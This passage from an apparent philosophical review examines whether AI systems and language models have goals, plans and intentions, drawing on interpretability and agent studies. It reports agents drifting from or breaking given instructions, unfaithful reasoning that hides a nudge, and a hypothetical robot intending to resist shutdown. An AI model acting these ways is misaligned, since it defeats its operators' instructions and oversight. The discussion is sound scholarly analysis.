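The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. But there are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some of these matches must be due to chance. The model's moves also generally fit the real grid better than they fit the single most likely recovered map.

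It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. When the researchers altered the model's activity in one layer at the points the probe had read, its choices didn't change. The model's choices changed only when the researchers intervened in every layer at once, at certain points in the text. The researchers consider the causal question open. They also decoded some upcoming moves.

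Even if the model does use its map, representing where the goal square is isn't enough for having an aim. The model also represents where the walls are, without representing them as places to get to. The probe is therefore better evidence of something like a belief than of something like a desire. Researchers could better test for the desire by adapting outcome devaluation experiments on rats. They could tell the model to avoid the square, check that its map stays the same, and look for what changes inside it when its route changes.

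### Is there a fact about the goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein, or just to stop being hungry. The goal can always be described in more detail, and they see no general way to tell which description is right. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random and purposeful movement then look the same, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the model is set up. If there is a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

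They don't think looking inside a system solves the problem. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different means, so there may be no common inner sign to find. And a mouse may be searching for cheese when all it has in mind is something yellow. They trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

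That experiment is weaker than it looks. The weights determine what each network does, so if the two tasks call for different answers, running the networks would probably be enough to tell them apart. The difference could therefore be present in the weights even though the probes failed to extract it. Arghal and colleagues also read a model's activity while it was working, which is a different and probably easier task than reading its weights.

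The problem of detail is harder to answer, but it affects animals and people too, and further experiments can reduce it. Moving the coin ruled out one description of the program's goal, and offering a hungry mouse bread would rule out one description of the mouse's. Some descriptions may fit the results of every possible test equally well, and there may then be no fact about which is right. That would make the goal vague, but it wouldn't make the goal depend on the observer.

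Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score on its own doesn't reveal a hidden property called goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that their measure shows how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides. Once someone has chosen the variables, though, they can't also choose the score.

### Goals that drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to a goal they are given. The models traded simulated stocks while messages pressed them towards a competing goal. All of them drifted from their original goal to some extent, and drifted more in long, demanding runs.

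Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The models had to maximise profit while under pressure from news and messages to cut emissions. If a model invests its whole budget, its drift is the share of the money in the wrong stocks, so 0 means it has kept to its goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models hardly did.

The researchers then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued the drift. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal, but in a longer test where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did. Some models bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

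Some drift is better described as one goal overriding another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in sequence, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another. Comments in the code argued for the opposite value. When told to put efficiency before security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task, but it rarely did so when told to put security first. Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values more strongly than others, which would mean that the agent became less obedient without becoming less goal-directed.

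*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still lack an agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives. Persistence is easier to measure. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents keep working until they have completed a stated number of items, and reports that even stronger agents still have difficulty when the number is high.

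### Contradictions across repeated attempts

Another approach is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

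Suppose two faulty thermostats are set to 20 degrees. One always holds the room at 18. The other holds it at 18 half the time and at 22 the other half. The average squared error is 4 for both. All of the first one's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second averages 20 degrees, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (inconsistency between attempts) rather than consistent bias. Larger models in one family were more coherent on easy questions, but not on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents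 than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This measure can be misleading because it is a share, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. A third thermostat that varied between 19.5 and 20.5 would also have an incoherence of 1, although it would be much more accurate than the one stuck at 18. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size when applied to Hägele and colleagues' data.

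Graham and colleagues counted contradictions instead. They asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, that had either high stakes or an obvious good answer. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. If the 20 answers to a question split evenly between two positions, the model counts as holding two. If 19 agree and one doesn't, it counts as holding about 1.2.

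Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. A model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. The low figure for ordinary models suggests that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from unclear questions, or from choices between options the models had no reason to prefer. It doesn't prove that the models are coherent, since developers train them to give settled answers to many questions of this kind.

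Contradictions between attempts also differ from an agent undoing its own work, because each attempt starts afresh. They are more like twenty people giving different answers than one person who keeps changing their mind. A model might pursue a different goal in each attempt and still control what it does every time. Shea's argument that agents need some unity of purpose applies more directly to conflicts within a single attempt.

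### Agents that need not plan

Some philosophers have tried to say what makes a trained system an agent without relying on a single score. Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning programs, which try out actions and learn from rewards, meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He also argues that programs of this kind that use a model of their surroundings to search through possible futures can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. Leonard Dung instead describes agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons.

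*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) also lists goal-directedness and planning as separate dimensions of agency, along with representation, expectation, decision-making, learning and autonomy. Its example of an agent that ranks low on these dimensions is a sponge larva. The larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva, or a robot vacuum cleaner, is an agent of some kind. A grain of sand might drift along the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information or energy to get there.

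Listing planning separately doesn't prove that control is possible without it. The larva is better evidence. If it controls its swimming and can't intend anything, the third reading is false. Whether it controls its swimming depends on the theory. Burge would probably say it does, while Shepherd and Kelley would ask whether any state of the larva represents the reef as a destination.

The program that ran past the coin also raises a problem for the second reading. A thermostat serves the householder's intention, but Langosco and colleagues had trained the program to get the coin, so running past it served no intention of theirs. The program still steered round obstacles on its way to the end of the level. If that was control, it served either the program's own intention or none at all. A program that only reacts to what is on the screen has no obvious place for an intention in Bratman's sense,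 since it settles nothing in advance. Language models are harder to judge because they can write out a plan before they act.

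## 2023–2026: Intentions in language models

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. By itself, the model stores nothing from one conversation to the next. But developers train models to write out their reasoning before answering, and build agents around them by adding tools, a memory and often a written plan.

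Whether "a language model" has intentions may depend on whether we mean the bare model, a model that reasons in text, or an agent. Suppose someone wants help with a train journey on Friday. The bare model can complete the sentence "The best train is the" with "9:40". A model that reasons in text can first compare the trains and write down which one to take. An agent can make a note on Monday to buy a ticket for the 9:40, then buy it on Thursday. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) draws a similar distinction, treating questions about inner representation as mainly about the model and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot built on it.

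Saying that a language model only predicts the next word does not settle whether it has intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of dismissal the "redescription fallacy". It ignores the later training that fits models for other tasks, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. For example, natural selection favoured spiders that left offspring, but "reproducing" does not fully describe what a spider is doing when it crosses a table.

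### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning inside a bare model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written the second line without a rhyme in mind until it needed one, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end on it.

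Single units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features affected which others. At the line break, before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which leads up to a comparison.

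This was evidence about the imitation, so the researchers intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit" and its earlier words changed to fit. When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". Changing the features at other points in the text had no effect. Across 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end in the added word 70% of the time.

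The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

Later studies used models with public weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 of them, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They took the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added this difference to its activity at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model finish the second line again. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words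 in the second line must have been leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes that word and also shapes the words that prepare for it. Being able to read the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, since a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without needing a plan. They gave models in the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion weights did this consistently. Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped smaller models that had got it wrong. In couplets, though, even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead.

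The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in the model that Maar and colleagues studied most closely, the coming rhyme mainly affected words near the end of the line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found another reason for caution. In the larger models they tested, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The others relied on the last word of the first line throughout, which seems closer to repeatedly checking that word than to settling on a rhyme in advance.

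All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones. Planning increased with size in most of the comparisons, so larger models may well plan further ahead, but that is an extrapolation.

### An aim or a forecast?

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asks whether such states resemble intentions. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), he describes five marks of an intention. It directs behaviour rather than just describing the world. It can concern the distant future as well as the next moment. It can be abstract, like an intention to get a well-paid job, or very detailed. It involves commitment, and it interacts with other intentions in planning.

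Williams tests both the rhyme features and "function vectors" against these marks. Other researchers had found function vectors in models that pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model answers "down". The researchers extracted the pattern of activity responsible and inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", and the model answered "rare". The pattern seems to represent the task of finding the opposite and to make the model carry it out.

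But a state that makes a model write "rabbit" might only be a forecast that the text will contain "rabbit". During initial training, a model predicts text written by others, so the state may have developed because it improved predictions and not because it directed anything. Williams suggests that whether the state is a forecast or an intention could differ between models, since some later training rewards them for text they produce themselves. It could also differ between moments, because the same state may be active while a model is only reading a prompt.

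The interventions don't settle whether the model was aiming at the rhyme word or only forecasting it. Adding "green" changed the line to fit the representation, as one would expect if the representation were an aim. But a system that writes whatever it forecasts would also write "green" if its forecast were altered. A better test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line. If the model was only forecasting, it should then predict a different ending, but if it was aiming at "rabbit", it should look for another way to end on that word.

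Williams finds that the model's features match intentions least well on commitment. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and both influence the line, and a random draw helps decide which word the model writes, whereas an intention is supposed to settle such questions. The two features are more like the guiding desires of Bratman's video-game player, who steers towards each of two targets while knowing it is impossible to hit both. If the features direct the model at all, they are aims but not intentions in Bratman's sense.

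Williams's verdict is mixed, and he doubts that the question has a clean yes or no answer. He is more positive in a paper on whether AI models can be artists, written with Nina Rajcic, Anders Søgaard and others. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some models.

### Taking away the reason to act

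Another approach defines intention by how an agent would choose if things were different, so it doesn't require identifying a particular state inside the model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) starts from a definition in which an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth £60,000 to Bob, the insurer will pay £100,000, and he doesn't care about the car.

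| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | £40,000 | £0 |
| The insurer pays either way | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| The car is destroyed either way | £40,000 | £0 |

If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

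The simple test needs refining because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 5 and gets three benefits worth 4 each: she helps people, looks good to her friends and pays less tax. Donating is therefore worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could have one of the benefits without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. The simple test wrongly implies that she intends none of them. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if she could have them anyway. Having any two of the benefits without donating would be worth 8, so she would keep the money. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because adding it to a set never changes whether she would donate.

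The definition handles means and side effects well. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off before it finishes, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. Bratman's Strategic Bomber doesn't intend to kill the children, because he would still bomb the factory if they were going to die anyway.

But the definition covers only the intention behind a single choice, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from intentions for the future. It doesn't require an agent to have decided anything in advance, to rule out rival options or to resist reconsideration. Their simple test implies that the video-game player intends to hit each target, since a guaranteed hit on either one would remove the reason to play. McCann also holds that the player intends to hit each target, contrary to Bratman.

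Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition of intention, which they use to assess language models. They prove that it agrees with their definition based on the agent's own picture of the world if the agent would always adapt in the best way. A thermostat comes close to passing the behavioural test, since it leaves the boiler off when the room is going to be warm anyway. If passing this test is enough for intention, the first reading, on which we must intend exactly what we control, is easier to defend, but intending then requires little more than having a goal.

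### Plans in a text file

Written plans come closer to what Bratman described. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that other researchers built to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written backstory and a file of memories. Every day the program gives important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the day and can revise it as things happen. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into its plans.

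Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such systems "full-fledged planning agents". They argue that these agents can have beliefs and desires under most theories, though not under those that require conscious experience. The table compares the three kinds of system with the roles Bratman gave to intentions.

| Role | Bare model | Model reasoning in text | Agent with a written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling what to do | Weak: rival endings stay active together | Until the answer ends, unless it writes something different | Until something changes the file |
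| Prompting a search for means | Usually a few words ahead | Yes, within one answer | Yes, over hours or days |
| Excluding rivals | Makes them less likely | Only if the clash comes up in the reasoning | Only if something checks new options against the plan |
| Resisting reconsideration | Hardly arises | Varies | Varies with the model and the pressure on it |
| Steering conduct | Yes, in some couplets | Often, but not reliably | Yes, if the model follows the plan it reads |

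A language model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which Miles Turpin and others nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often argued for those answers without mentioning the nudge. If the answer came first, the reasoning was closer to an after-the-fact justification than a plan.

An agent's plan can fail because the model may read the file containing it and do something else. A 1988 planning program had a filter that blocked options incompatible with its plans. A Smallville agent's plan is only part of the text that its model takes into account. This makes the agent flexible, but its commitment to the plan depends on how the model responds to that text, as tests of goal drift showed.

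Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about the chatbots themselves. They argue that language models have robust inner representations of the world, but that having beliefs, desires and intentions also requires stable dispositions to act and outputs consistent enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but inconclusive. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also think that looking inside models for intentions is too fragile a method unless it is grounded in behaviour.

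### Role-play and borrowed purposes

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, when a language model agent writes "buy a ticket for the 9:40" in a file, the words have no literal meaning, at least as the agent's own words.

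*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that a model's outputs get their meaning from the intentions behind its design. On this view, a model's plan is like the setting on a thermostat's dial, which gets its meaning from people. This would support the second reading, that what we control must serve something intended, if the intention can be someone else's. But it doesn't explain a system that pursues something nobody wanted, like the program that ran past the coin.

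Murray Shanahan and others compare a chatbot to an actor playing a character. A model trained on human writing has to track what a writer is trying to do, but it can continue the text as that writer would without sharing the writer's purpose, just as an actor can play Macbeth without intending to kill anyone. But an actor who pours tea in a play really pours it, and has to stop before the cup overflows. Similarly, if an agent playing a helpful assistant changes a booking because the train is cancelled, the booking really changes. Calling this role-play casts doubt on whether the agent intends the journey, but not on whether it adjusted the booking to reach a goal.

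### The same agent on Thursday

Another objection is that a genuine agent must be a single agent over time. One version compares a person's earlier and later selves to members of a team. A person does part of a job on Monday because they expect to do the rest on Thursday, and on Thursday they continue it as a job shared with their earlier self. According to this argument, current AI systems lack the kind of agency that people have because they don't coordinate with their future selves in this way.

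A written plan partly answers the objection. A coding agent may end a session with a note that two tests still fail and that the next session should leave the database alone, and the next session then continues from that note. But it might also continue from a stranger's note. When Menon and colleagues gave models a trading run in which a different model had drifted from its goal, several continued the drift.

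People usually remember making a plan as well as reading what they wrote down. Language models may have a little of this kind of memory within a single conversation. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity, and that they have some ability to recall earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they were given. This ability doesn't extend to a plan made in an earlier conversation when only a written file remains.

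The argument gives good reason to doubt that these systems govern themselves over time, but weaker reason to doubt that they control anything, because a system can control a short task without being the same agent next week.

### Whose plan is it?

If the Friday traveller loses their diary, they still intend to take the 9:40. If somebody changes the entry to 10:10, they will probably notice. An agent whose only record of its plan is a file may lose the plan if the file disappears, and may follow an altered version without any sign that something is wrong. The file therefore seems more like an instruction the agent receives than an intention of its own.

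A plan that the agent could only read and obey would hardly be its own, but the model wrote this plan in light of the agent's memories and goals, and can rewrite it when circumstances change. The Smallville agent's designers gave it the goal of holding a party, but not its plans for inviting the guests. Employees also get many of their goals from other people, and we still count their plans as theirs. The plan therefore seems to belong to the whole agent, meaning the model together with its memory and files, to the extent that the agent keeps these parts consistent with one another.

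Now suppose the file vanishes while the agent is entering card details to pay for the ticket. The model still has the booking page, so if the site rejects the card number because a digit is missing, the agent can correct it and try again. It no longer controls the journey, because nothing will make it change the ticket if the line closes on Friday, but it still controls what goes into the form.

This is a problem for the third reading, on which only something that can intend has control. If the written plan made the agent capable of intending, and the agent can't write another, deleting the file removes that capacity without removing its control over the form. A defender could say that the model still has an intention for the next few seconds, but that intention would have to be whatever is guiding the correction, since the plan is gone. The defender could also deny that the agent ever controlled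 the form, but would need a reason other than the missing plan, since the agent corrects the card number the same way with or without the plan.
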